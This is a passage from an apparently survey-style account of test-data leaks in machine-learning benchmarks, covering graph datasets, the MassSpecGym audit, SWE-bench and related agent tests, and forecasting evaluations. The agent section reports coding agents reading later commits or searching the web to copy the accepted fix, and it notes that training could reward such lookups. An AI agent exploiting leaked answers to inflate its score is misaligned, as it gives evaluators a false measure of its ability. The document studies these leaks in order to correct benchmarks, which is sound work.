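MAGNN's leak came from how the program loaded the data, which were themselves sound. Two other popular datasets, squirrel and chameleon, had a leak in the data itself, so it affected everyone who used them. Both are graphs of English Wikipedia articles, with links where one article refers to another. The task is to predict which of five traffic levels an article has. Researchers used these graphs to test networks designed for heterophily, meaning that links tend to join nodes of different categories. Standard networks such as GCN were widely believed to do badly on such graphs.

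In *A Critical Look at the Evaluation of GNNs under Heterophily*, Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) noticed large groups of nodes with identical links and traffic. In chameleon, 92 nodes had the same 18 neighbours and exactly 14,480 visits a month. Some articles may naturally share all their links, but with traffic ranging up to about 850,000 visits, so many are very unlikely to have the same number. Duplicates made up 2,978 of the 5,201 nodes in squirrel and 1,387 of the 2,277 in chameleon.

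Copies from the same group were in both the training and the test data, so a network could classify a test article by repeating the answer for a training article with the same links. GraphSAGE, another standard network, classified 74.9% of the duplicates in chameleon correctly but only 46.2% of the other articles. In squirrel the figures were 51.7% and 34.7%.

Almost every group had one node that also received links from other articles. Platonov and colleagues took that node to be the real article and removed the rest of the group. They then trained and tested 17 models on both versions of the data. The table shows the accuracy of five of them, with their ranks among the 17 in brackets. FSGNN, GloGNN and FAGCN were designed for heterophily.

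| Model | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, filtered | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGNN | 68.9% (1) | 35.9% (10) | 77.9% (1) | 40.6% (4) |
| GloGNN | 61.2% (3) | 35.1% (14) | 70.0% (3) | 25.9% (17) |
| FAGCN | 47.6% (4) | 41.1% (1) | 64.2% (5) | 41.9% (1) |
| GCN | 39.1% (6) | 39.5% (2) | 50.2% (10) | 40.9% (3) |
| GAT | 32.2% (14) | 35.6% (11) | 45.0% (16) | 39.2% (9) |

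On squirrel, FSGNN led GCN by 29.9 points before the correction and trailed it by 3.6 points afterwards. By the gap formula, both methods shared the leak, but it helped FSGNN much more. The leak also greatly helped an ordinary neural network that took each article's list of links as input, because duplicate articles have identical lists. That network came second on both original datasets.

Removing the duplicates also made the datasets much smaller, which could lower accuracy even without a leak. This is unlikely to explain the changes on squirrel, where GCN, GAT and several other models did slightly better on the filtered data. On chameleon, only 890 articles remained, and the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 2 to 5 points for most models. The top four models are within 1.3 points of each other, so their order is uncertain.

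The corrected ranking is not final. Zheng, Bei and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Message Passing in Heterophilous Graph Neural Networks*, later benchmarked 13 existing methods on the filtered datasets, with new splits and a new search for each method's settings. GloGNN, which had come last on filtered chameleon with 25.9%, reached 41.0%. H2GCN, another specialised network, rose from 26.8% to 42.3%, while GCN changed only from 40.9% to 42.1%. The new splits may explain part of this, but the earlier test probably also used unsuitable settings for the two specialised networks.

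In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the best existing method on both filtered datasets was ACM-GCN, a specialised network that beat GCN by 3.1 points on chameleon and 2.4 on squirrel. Their own network, CMGNN, did better, but its lead over ACM-GCN on chameleon was 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 4.9.

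## Identifying molecules: a faulty component passed from paper to paper

Chemists often identify an unknown substance, such as a pollutant or a drug's breakdown product, with a tandem mass spectrometer. The instrument breaks the molecules into fragments and records a spectrum, which is a list of peaks. Each peak gives a fragment's mass (strictly, its mass divided by its electric charge) and how common it was. Working back from the peaks to the molecule is hard, and most spectra from a sample never get matched to a structure (Asher, Stienstra and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools*).

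MassSpecGym is the main benchmark for programs that attempt this. Its test data contains 17,556 spectra of about 3,000 molecules. In the retrieval task, a program gets a spectrum and a list of candidate molecules and has to pick the right one. The hit rate is the share of spectra for which it ranks the right molecule first. In the generation task there is no list, so the program has to construct the molecule itself, and accuracy is the share of spectra for which its first proposal is correct. Both tasks have a version in which the program also gets the chemical formula, which gives the number of atoms of each element but not how they connect. The scores below are for that version unless stated otherwise.

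*MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev et al., 2026) audited the benchmark's first year of use and found problems in at least 18 of the 26 papers that reported results on it.

### How the audit worked

Liu and colleagues collected 34 papers from before May 2026 that used MassSpecGym. Eight used it only as a source of data. For the other 26, they checked the task settings, the origin of the training data, any components taken from elsewhere, the definitions of the scores, and any public code and checkpoints. They then reran or rebuilt several methods to measure how much each error mattered. They also wrote programs designed to cheat, to see whether they would score well on the benchmark.

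The auditors include makers of MassSpecGym and developers of MIST, DiffMS and FRIGID, three of the methods they had to correct. Much of the audit therefore corrects their own work. They were also judging competitors' methods and recommending their own replacements, although they have released code that lets others check the results.

The benchmark's own split is strict. It measures the distance between two molecules by counting the chemical bonds outside their largest shared piece:

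distance = bonds in A + bonds in B − 2 × bonds in the largest shared piece

Two molecules with 20 and 21 bonds that share an 18-bond piece are 20 + 21 − 2 × 18 = 5 apart. MassSpecGym requires a distance of at least 10 between training and test molecules, so one of these two could not be in the training set while the other was in the test set. The leaks came mostly from imported components that researchers had trained on other data.

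### The MIST encoder

Many recent generators work in two stages. An encoder turns the spectrum into a fingerprint, a list of thousands of yes-or-no entries that show which small structures the molecule contains. A decoder then turns the fingerprint into a molecule. Decoders can train on millions of molecules that have no measured spectrum, because a program can calculate the fingerprint of any known molecule. Researchers have therefore concentrated on decoders and reused an existing encoder.

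That encoder is usually MIST, which Goldman, Wohlwend and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Annotating metabolite mass spectra with domain-inspired chemical formula transformers*. *DiffMS* (Bohde, Manjrekar and colleagues, 2025) presented a new decoder and came with a trained MIST checkpoint, which other researchers loaded into their own systems. In *One Small Step with Fingerprints, One Giant Leap*, Neo, Lim and colleagues (2025) combined MIST with the MolForge decoder and reported 28% accuracy, which they described as a tenfold improvement over earlier methods.

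Liu and colleagues rebuilt this combination and found that its accuracy depended on how many spectra the program processed at once. The table also gives the similarity between the predicted and true fingerprints, which is the number of entries that are "yes" in both divided by the number that are "yes" in at least one.

| Encoder | Spectra per batch | Fingerprint similarity | Accuracy of MIST + MolForge |
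|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMS checkpoint | 24 | 0.812 | 31.75% |
| DiffMS checkpoint | 1 | 0.457 | 10.73% |
| Clean encoder | – | – | 3.29% |

A correct encoder gives a spectrum the same fingerprint whatever else is in the batch. The audit found two faults in this encoder: a programming error visible in the code and an unexplained problem with the checkpoint.

The programming error concerns padding. Spectra have different numbers of peaks, so a program that processes several together fills up the shorter ones with empty positions. MIST uses attention and calculates each position's weight from a score with the softmax function:

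weight of position i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all positions

A mask should set the score of every empty position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The original MIST and DiffMS code instead added a list of true and false values to the scores. True counts as 1 in addition, so the score of each empty position rose by 1. In an invented example, two real peaks have scores of 2 and 1, and an empty position has a score of 0.

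| | First peak | Second peak | Empty position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before masking | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight with a correct mask | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Weight with no mask | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Weight with the faulty mask | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The faulty mask gives the empty position as much weight as a real peak, which is more than it would have with no mask. The mistake is easy to miss even after an attempted repair. The audit's guide for reviewing new submissions describes a variant in which the code builds a correct mask but then also adds the old one.

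This error alone does not explain the high scores. Empty positions contain no information about the molecule, so they should blur the fingerprints, yet the DiffMS checkpoint did far better with padding than without. Liu and colleagues write that its predictions look like those of a model that has seen test data. But they could not reproduce the inflated scores by following the documented training recipe, so they do not know what went wrong.

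Processing one spectrum at a time removes the padding, and therefore the mask error, but does not change the weights. The combination still scored 10.73%, over three times its score with a clean encoder, which suggests that the checkpoint is unreliable at any batch size. The retrieval results also suggest this. With the batching problem fixed, the DiffMS checkpoint had a hit rate of 46.42%, while MIST's original score on the benchmark was 9.57%.

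If "tenfold" is taken literally, the earlier methods in Neo and colleagues' comparison scored about 2.8%, so MIST + MolForge would be only slightly better at 3.29%. The decoder may still be good, but the evidence for a large improvement came from the encoder. As with the early Trajectron++ code, researchers who had made no mistake of their own inherited the error by building on a published component.

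### Simulated spectra as a route for leaks

Measured spectra are scarce, so researchers also train encoders on simulated ones. A simulator such as GLACIER predicts the spectrum of a known molecule. Test information can leak into the encoder's training if the simulator was trained on the test spectra, or if researchers use it to simulate training spectra for the test molecules.

Liu and colleagues tested both by training one GLACIER model on the benchmark's training data and another on all of its data. They used each model to simulate 20 spectra per molecule for about 4 million molecules, once with the test molecules added and once without. They then trained a MIST encoder on each of the four resulting collections, together with the same measured spectra, and compared these encoders with one trained without simulated data.

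| Simulator's training data | Molecules simulated | Fingerprint similarity | Retrieval hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, validation and test | 4 million + test molecules | 0.475 | 47.01% |
| Training, validation and test | 4 million | 0.449 | 43.42% |
| Training only | 4 million + test molecules | 0.447 | 43.16% |
| Training only | 4 million | 0.433 | 40.31% |
| No simulated spectra | – | 0.262 | 9.57% |

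Only the last two rows are free of these leaks. Using a contaminated simulator added 3.1 points, simulating the test molecules added 2.9, and doing both added 6.7. Some of the simulator's effect may come from the extra training data rather than from the test spectra. The MIST encoder received no measured test spectra in any of the five settings, so checking its own training data for them would have found nothing.

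The leaks are small compared with the apparent benefit of simulated data, which raised the hit rate from 9.57% to 40.31% without using any test molecules. However, the 4 million molecules include some fairly similar to the test molecules, because the pool excludes only those within a distance of 2, while the benchmark's split requires a distance of 10. The 40.31% is therefore a valid score for a program with access to a large chemical database, but weaker evidence that MIST can identify molecules unlike any it has seen.

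Close relatives of the test molecules were a more serious problem in *FRIGID* (Bohde, Liu and colleagues, 2026). FRIGID generates a molecule, simulates its spectrum, and then regenerates the parts that do not fit the measured peaks. Bohde and colleagues reported an accuracy above 18%, a relative improvement of 70% on the previous best. But the training data for their MIST encoder included simulated spectra of molecules selected for their resemblance to the test molecules. Although exact matches had been removed, the selection still depended on the test molecules' structures, which would be unknown in real use.

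FRIGID's accuracy fell from 18.29% to 9.05% with the clean MIST encoder from the fourth row of the table. The new evaluation also includes 474 spectra that the old one left out because their molecules contain elements MIST could not handle. These explain little of the drop, because FRIGID's old score would still have been 17.8% if they had been included and it had failed on all of them.

The baseline's score was probably inflated too. A 70% improvement to 18.29% implies a previous best of about 10.8%, close to the 10.73% that MIST + MolForge gets from the faulty checkpoint at batch size 1. If only FRIGID's score were corrected, it would appear to lose to that baseline. With both corrected, the baseline scores 3.29% and FRIGID leads by 5.8 points, down from 7.6. FRIGID's score is now 2.8 times the baseline's, up from 1.7 times. This comparison is fair only if both corrected scores come from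 equally good encoders.

### Relatives of test molecules in the decoder's data

Decoders can also learn from molecules that resemble those in the test set, because developers usually remove only exact matches from the training data. Liu and colleagues suspected that much of the decoders' reported progress came from memorising these similar molecules. In one of their examples, the encoder's fingerprint was poor, but the decoder still produced the right molecule by slightly modifying a near-copy from its training data.

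To measure the effect, they trained 18 decoders, one for each combination of three collection sizes and six levels of filtering, and paired each with the same clean encoder. The table shows the accuracy for four of the filtering levels. Similarity is again the overlap between two fingerprints.

| Size of collection | Test molecules added | Exact matches removed | Similarity of 0.7 or more removed | Similarity of 0.6 or more removed |
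|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 8.26% | 7.95% | 6.41% | 6.04% |
| 10 million | 8.93% | 9.15% | 8.60% | 8.19% |
| 50 million | 9.56% | 9.50% | 8.99% | 8.87% |

Removing relatives with a similarity of 0.7 or more lowered the score by 1.5 points in the smallest collection, which had the highest concentration of them, and by about half a point in the others. Adding the test molecules themselves made almost no difference. A likely reason is that the encoder limits the whole system, since a decoder that has memorised the right molecule still needs a good fingerprint to find it.

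These results support a weaker claim than the one Liu and colleagues set out to test. Relatives of the test molecules in the decoder's training data raise scores, but by much less than the faulty encoders did. The experiment may understate the total effect because the encoder's training data still contained such relatives. Accuracy was much higher for test molecules with close relatives in either component's training data, although those molecules may also be easier to identify for other reasons.

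Liu and colleagues recommend always removing exact matches, and also removing close relatives before claiming that a method works on unfamiliar molecules. Asher and colleagues followed this advice only in part in their November 2026 paper. They trained a decoder on the audit's filtered collection of 50 million molecules. But their encoder, like those of the two public generators they tested, had been trained on simulated spectra of molecules from PubChem, a large public database, after removing only exact matches.

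They discuss this as a limitation. In their test, FRIGID identified 24% of 50 molecules that are well documented in the literature and 6% of 50 that are almost undocumented. Part of the gap may be because the well-documented molecules also had closer relatives in the encoder's data, with a median similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.82 for the others.

Asher and colleagues also give 23.9% as the best accuracy on MassSpecGym's generation task and name MS-GPT as the leading model. The current version of that model's paper, *MS-GPT* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports only 10.2%. A change of encoder like FRIGID's would explain the difference, but this is unconfirmed. Whether a new generator with 15% accuracy looks like an advance depends on which figure it is compared with.

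### Formulas in the task that withholds them

In the harder version of retrieval, a program is given the molecule's mass but not its formula. Some papers reported scores for this version although their methods used the true formula. Liu and colleagues showed how much the formula helps by discarding every candidate with the wrong one and choosing at random from the rest, without using the peaks. The hit rate rose from 0.43% to 12.98%.

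A program can instead predict the formula from the spectrum, but this can leak test data if the program was trained on the test spectra. MIST-CF, one such program, ranked the right formula first for 50.5% of test spectra after normal training and for 66.5% after training on the test spectra. When MIST used MIST-CF's top five formulas for each spectrum, its retrieval hit rate was 32.36% with the normally trained version and 35.42% with the contaminated one.

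### Correct answers in a different text format

The retrieval task had a leak in its candidate lists. SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as text, allows several spellings of the same molecule. For example, ethanol can be CCO or OCC. MassSpecGym used a program called RDKit to convert the decoys to a standard spelling, but the correct answers kept their original spelling from the various collections of measured spectra they came from.

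The formula C2H6O, for example, fits only ethanol and dimethyl ether. If the list contains OCC and COC, a model can learn that RDKit would have written ethanol as CCO, and so infer that OCC is the correct answer without using any chemistry or the spectrum.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated the leak with a classifier based on ChemBERTa, a language model for SMILES text. They trained it to tell correct answers from decoys by their text alone, and it ranked the right molecule first in 99.66% of cases without using a spectrum. They also tested two recent designs that do use spectra. One matches the output of DreaMS, an encoder for spectra, to ChemBERTa's representation of each candidate. The other, based on the Chemformer model, ranks the candidates and then generates a molecule to refine the ranking.

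| Method | Receives the spectrum | Hit rate, original formats | Hit rate, matching formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBERTa classifier | No | 99.66% | 8.2% |
| DreaMS + ChemBERTa | Yes | 82.41% | 6.70% |
| Chemformer, two stages | Yes | 63.89% | 7.60% |
| Random choice | No | 3.06% | 3.06% |

After Liu and colleagues converted all candidates to RDKit's spelling, both models that use spectra scored slightly below the classifier that doesn't use them. The two models still beat random choice, but this is therefore no evidence that they had learned to interpret spectra. The classifier can also beat random choice because the correct answers differ from the decoys in ways other than spelling. Chemists have mostly measured common, easily made molecules, while the decoys come from across PubChem.

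Liu and colleagues recommend checking for such shortcuts by replacing every spectrum with the same constant values and confirming that the score drops. If a model relies entirely on the spectrum, its score should fall to about the level of random choice. A higher score means that the candidates themselves contain clues to the correct answer. It is also useful to train a second model without spectra, as with the ChemBERTa classifier, because a model trained on real spectra may behave unpredictably when it receives a constant. The second model's score shows how much a model can learn to infer from the candidates alone.

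### Corrected rankings

The corrections changed the order of the retrieval methods considerably. In the next table, a dash means Liu and colleagues list no correction. ICEBERG simulates a spectrum for each candidate and compares it with the measured one. FLARE and JESTR learn to match spectra with molecules. MIST's first score comes from FRIGID's original encoder and the second from the clean encoder trained on simulated spectra.

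| Method | Inflated hit rate | Corrected hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| DreaMS + ChemBERTa | 82.41% | 6.70% |
| Chemformer, two stages | 63.89% | 7.60% |
| MIST with simulated spectra | 53.76% | 40.31% |
| ICEBERG | 36.18% | – |
| FLARE | 22.66% | – |
| JESTR | 11.82% | – |

DreaMS + ChemBERTa falls from first place to last. It had led FLARE by 60 points and now trails it by 16. This change is too large to be explained by chance, because the 99.9% confidence intervals extend only about one point either side of these two methods' scores. MIST moves to first place even though it lost 13 points, because the two methods ahead of it lost far more.

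In the generation task, by contrast, Liu and colleagues report that the order of the methods stayed much the same, although accuracies fell sharply. Many of the methods had used a faulty MIST encoder, so the error had raised their scores together. It would therefore have misled readers less about which decoder was best than about how often any of them was right.

Unequal scoring rules can distort these comparisons even when the models are free of leakage. The InChIKey, a standard identifier for molecules, has 27 characters. The first 14 describe how the atoms connect, and most of the rest cover details such as their arrangement in space, which spectra often cannot reveal. MassSpecGym counts a match on the first 14 as correct. Requiring all 27 to match would lower FRIGID's accuracy from 9.05% to 4.97% on the same predictions.

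The audit also corrected a baseline that had looked stronger than it was. Khoo and Barzilay had argued in 2026 that machine learning did worse than a nearest-neighbour search, which looks up the most similar training spectrum. Liu and colleagues found that Khoo and Barzilay's code considered only training spectra with the same formula as the test spectrum, and skipped any test spectrum without such a match. On one split, this left 6,571 of 16,042 test spectra, presumably the easier ones. The splits also leaked. In a second, random split, 95.3% of the test spectra belonged to molecules that were also in the training data.

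Khoo later published a version of the lookup that makes a prediction for every spectrum. On MassSpecGym's official split, Liu and colleagues measured its hit rate at 13.13%, far below MIST's 40.31% but above JESTR's score and MIST's original 9.57%. The lookup therefore beats some published machine-learning methods under equal conditions.

### Candidate lists that still favour the right answer

The candidate lists were still unfair after every molecule had the same text format. PubChem returns molecules in a default order that tends to put well-known ones first. Liu and colleagues ranked the candidates in this order, without using the spectra, and got a hit rate of 49.98%, higher than any corrected score in the table above. Even counting the atoms whose arrangement in space is marked in the text gave 4.88%, about the same as two simple neural networks that use the spectrum (4.42% and 5.09%).

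MIST and ICEBERG may still be useful. The PubChem order works only because the test molecules are well known, and it would help little with a newly discovered one. But a model might learn the same preference for familiar molecules from its training data, and we can't tell from the hit rate alone how much of the model's success comes from the spectrum.

One possible remedy is to choose decoys that share the general properties of the correct answer. When Gupta and Skinnider tried this on MassSpecGym in 2026, a model that ignores the spectrum fell from a competitive score to near chance. The revised benchmark, MassSpecGym v1.5, standardises the text formats but does not yet solve this problem. Liu and colleagues call the design of fair candidate lists an open question.

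## Tests of AI agents: later code changes and later news within reach

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by running commands on a computer or searching the web. In most of the earlier cases, a model learned to use a leak during training, so a proper correction required retraining it. An agent encounters the leak only during the test, when the published test environment contains information from after the time at which the task is set. It benefits only if it finds and uses this information, so the same leak can raise one agent's score by several points and leave another's unchanged. To correct the score, researchers remove the information from the environment and run the same agent again without retraining it.

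### Repairs stored in SWE-bench's test environments

SWE-bench tests whether agents can repair real software faults. The original version has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, according to the official SWE-bench leaderboard. A popular subset, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks that software developers checked. The agent gets a user's description of a fault and the code from just before the project's developers fixed it. After the agent edits the code, automated tests check whether the fault is gone.

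Programmers usually store code with Git, which keeps every saved change as a commit. SWE-bench set each project back to the commit before the repair, which restored the old files but could leave the later commits in the same folder. In September 2025, a report on the SWE-bench project's GitHub page showed that agents could read these commits, including the repair. In one run on pytest, a tool for testing Python code, the agent noted that the fault was already fixed in later versions and set out to apply the same fix.

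The maintainers had written code to hide the later history and believed it worked. After the report, they prepared new environments without the relevant commits. They said the leak had affected a tiny fraction of runs and seemed to involve only recent models. The estimate was uncertain because it rested on a quick preliminary search and they had no automatic way to check old runs. No exact count seems to have appeared since, and there is no sign that the maintainers reran the older entries.

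The leak persisted in related tests. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that the environments of SWE-bench Verified are clean but that those of SWE-bench Pro, a newer test, still contain the repairs. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found the same fault in SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in several programming languages. The software that built its environments removed later commits only for Python projects. For other projects, it cut the link to the online copy but left the local history intact, so agents could look up the repair using identifiers in the task descriptions.

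Zheng and colleagues ran eight models on the 300 tasks with and without the later commits. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues measured the effect on SWE-bench Pro in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026). The table shows how removing the later commits changed the share of solved tasks.

| Test | Model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | −6.9 (from 57.45% to 50.58%) |
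| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | −3.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | −8.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | −5.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Qwen 3.6-flash | −2.0 |

The other models' scores on SWE-bench Pro barely changed. By the gap formula, the leak gave Opus 4.6 a false advantage of about 3.5 points over GPT-5.4 and almost 7 over models that did not use the leak. On Multilingual, Zheng and colleagues ran each model only once per condition. A drop of 2 points (6 tasks) could easily be chance, but a drop of 8 points (24 tasks) is less likely to be. None of the eight models did better after the cleanup, which also suggests that the effect is real.

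The leak may have affected scores that developers published for their own models. Gupta and colleagues matched or exceeded 61 of 66 published scores with their own agent software. Four of the five scores they could not match were on SWE-bench Pro, and one possible reason is that the developers ran those tests in leaky environments.

Deleting the whole history would be simple, but it would remove past commits that programmers legitimately use to understand a fault. *SWE-Time* (2026), a newer benchmark, instead gives agents a separate repository whose history ends at a set date. Cleanup can also fail unnoticed, so *Arctic-SWE* now checks that no references to later commits remain, rather than relying on the deletion command to report a failure. The check revealed that an earlier training run had gone 240 steps without the protection. Such a lapse is worse in training than in testing, because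 training could reward an agent for looking up repairs.

### Repairs on the web and in the model's memory

An agent with internet access can find the repair online even if the local history doesn't contain it. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, examined runs by Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. In 57% of them, the agent found the accepted repair or the repaired file on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the repair from the stored history. These figures do not show how much copying inflated the score, since the agent might have solved some of the tasks anyway. Cursor also has a commercial interest in how people rate coding models.

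Installed software can also contain clues. One Multilingual task concerns a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The test's developers built the environment after the bug was fixed, and an agent could discover this by running the installed copy of jq.

Blocking network access stops an agent from finding later information online. Zheng and colleagues did this, and the research group Epoch AI does it in its own runs, described in its *SWE-bench Verified*. But limiting what an agent can reach during a test doesn't remove what the model saw in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, reports that all the models it examined had seen at least some of the tasks and repairs. Models that had seen a task were also more likely to solve it, because some of the tests check for details that the task description leaves out. OpenAI stopped reporting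 scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam looked for memorization by giving models only the description of a fault and asking which file needed changing. The best accuracy was 76%, and models did better on SWE-bench Verified than on tasks from other projects. Memorization could explain the difference, but the Verified tasks might also have clearer descriptions or come from projects with more obvious file names.

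### An audit with matched controls

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, tested the memory explanation more strictly in October 2026. They drew 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and looked for a similar repair outside the benchmark to pair with each one. The two repairs in a pair had to:

- come from the same project
- have entered the code within a year of each other
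- differ by at most one in the number of changed files
- have descriptions that differed by at most 200 words

The researchers found a matching control for 199 of the 200 tasks among 5,172 candidates. They finished the matching before seeing any of the models' answers, so the results could not influence the choice of controls.

Yang and colleagues found that 63 of the 199 benchmark descriptions (31.7%) and 57 of the 199 controls (28.6%) included the name or full path of a file that needed changing. The similar rates suggest that this is common in bug reports generally, not just in SWE-bench. It is harmless in a test of repair, because a human programmer would read the same description, but in a test of memory it lets a model copy the file name instead of recalling it.

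The researchers removed 98 pairs in which at least one description revealed the answer, including 22 in which both did. They removed one more because both members concerned the same fault, which left 100 pairs. They then asked two models, which had no tools or web access, to name up to three files, and counted an answer as correct if at least one of the files was right.

| Model | Benchmark tasks | Matched controls | Gap (95% confidence interval) |
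|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | +10 points (−3 to +23) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | +7 points (−7 to +21) |

Both models did better on the benchmark, but the intervals include zero, so the result is inconclusive. If the interval narrows with the square root of the number of pairs, a 10-point gap would need about 170 pairs to be statistically significant. The original 199 pairs might have been enough, but half of them had revealed answers.

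Even a clear gap would not prove that the models remembered the benchmark, since its descriptions may be better written in ways that the matching did not capture. The models could also have remembered it without showing a gap, because the controls are public and older than GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so that model may have seen them too. A further experiment, in which the models had to reproduce part of the repair, failed because the scoring program recognised only one of the five answers that human reviewers judged to contain that part. Yang and colleagues drew no conclusion from the scores.

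They also examined nine benchmarks as run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a site that compares agents. For each, they asked whether tasks or answers could have reached the model through its training data, through searches during the test, or through the software around the agent. They could not rule out any of the three routes for any of the nine benchmarks (27 cases in all). This is limited evidence of leakage, because they required complete proof before ruling out a route and counted missing records as unknown. They confirmed leaks in four benchmarks, all through the surrounding software. The leaks were still present in three of these and historical in the fourth.

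### Old and new scores on one leaderboard

A leaderboard that keeps its old scores after a leak is fixed can rank a better new agent below an older one, because the older agent may have used the leak. The SWE-bench maintainers believed that only recent models had used the leak there. If so, the most doubtful scores are those of the strongest models tested shortly before the fix.

Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code removed from a project, shows that the distortion can be large. The removed code was still in the project's stored history. *Hodoscope* (2026), which presents a tool for finding unusual behaviour in records of agents' actions, reports that the maintainers removed the history and rescored the affected models.

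| Model | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

A leaderboard that combined MiniMax-M2.5's score from before the repair with GPT-5.2-Codex's score from after it would show a tie at 50%. When both are tested after the repair, GPT-5.2-Codex leads by 31 points. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because all ten scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had only 16 tasks. A drop of 12.5 points would then mean two fewer tasks solved.

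SWE-bench's leaderboard marks the runs that its team performed or checked, and its default view of Verified shows every model with the same agent software. This makes the models easier to compare, but readers also need to know which version of the environment each run used. The same applies to Epoch AI's scores, because Epoch changed its setup in February 2026. For a fair comparison, the old entries must be rerun or listed separately from the new ones.

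### Forecasting questions with known answers

Researchers also test whether language models can forecast events such as elections and missile launches. Waiting for new events takes months, so they often use questions that have already been settled and try to restrict the model to information from before the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains several ways this can fail.

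Many forecasting systems search the web, and researchers limit the search to pages from before a set date. The date that a search engine records for a page does not guarantee that everything on it is that old. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, give examples:

- A database of missile launches went online in 2017, but its owners kept adding launches until 2023.
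- An article from 2016 had a list of related stories beside it, including one about a launch in December 2023.
- A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

El Lahib and colleagues used 393 settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, to measure how often this happens. They collected about 100 pages per question through Google, with the date limit set to the day the question opened, and repeated the search with DuckDuckGo for 389 of them. A language model judged whether each page contained later information.

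| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave a strong hint or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The judging model gave the same rating as human reviewers on 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most of the disagreements were small.

El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training data ended. They measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

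| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with a strong hint or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |

With clean pages, the model did hardly better than it would have by always answering 50%. The leaky pages cut its error score by more than half. The effect is probably smaller in a typical test, because El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which at least one page gave the answer. They also gave the model only the leaky pages, while a real system would have to find them among many others.

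Removing every page with later information does not fully solve the problem. The original version of such a page might have misled the forecaster, so removing it can make the questions easier. Search engines also rank old pages using present-day knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

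The choice of questions can reveal answers without any search. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a 2025 test includes this among its settled questions. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be settled by 2025 only if it was "no". A question about whether something will happen before 2036 can be settled early only if it happens.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another revealed the answer in this way. The effect on scores is modest. A forecaster who recognises these questions and answers 50% to the rest would improve from 0.25 to about 0.24 in the first dataset and 0.225 in the second. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can leak much more, because the news mostly covers things that happened. On one such dataset, even simple classifiers answered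 over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

These leaks matter most in comparisons with people. Human forecasters made their predictions before the outcome, so later news can raise only the model's score. The model may also find the human forecasts online and copy them.

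In 2024, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety claimed in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* that their system did better than people. They had filtered out pages that obviously contained later information. Bosse and colleagues published a rebuttal, and Danny Halawi, another forecasting researcher, questioned the training cutoff of the underlying model, GPT-4o, since developers may add data from after a stated cutoff. The claim is doubtful but has not been refuted. Paleka and colleagues give no corrected score for the system, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove that removing the leaks would lower published results.

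The benchmark ForecastBench avoids these leaks by testing models on events that have not happened yet. A faster alternative is to save copies of web pages before the outcome is known and let the model read only those. The forecasting company FutureSearch built such a collection, but its system used a live Google search to rank the saved pages, so later information could influence which ones the model saw first.

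## Time-series forecasting: whole-series preprocessing and dropped test windows

A time series is a list of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a river's daily flow or a city's hourly electricity use. Two errors have distorted comparisons between methods that forecast such series from their past values. Many researchers leaked test data by computing a model's inputs from the whole series, including the test period. Many also used test code that skips the last part of the test data. Scores in the same table may therefore come from different test data, although skipping data is not a leak because it gives no model forbidden information.

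### Decomposition before the split

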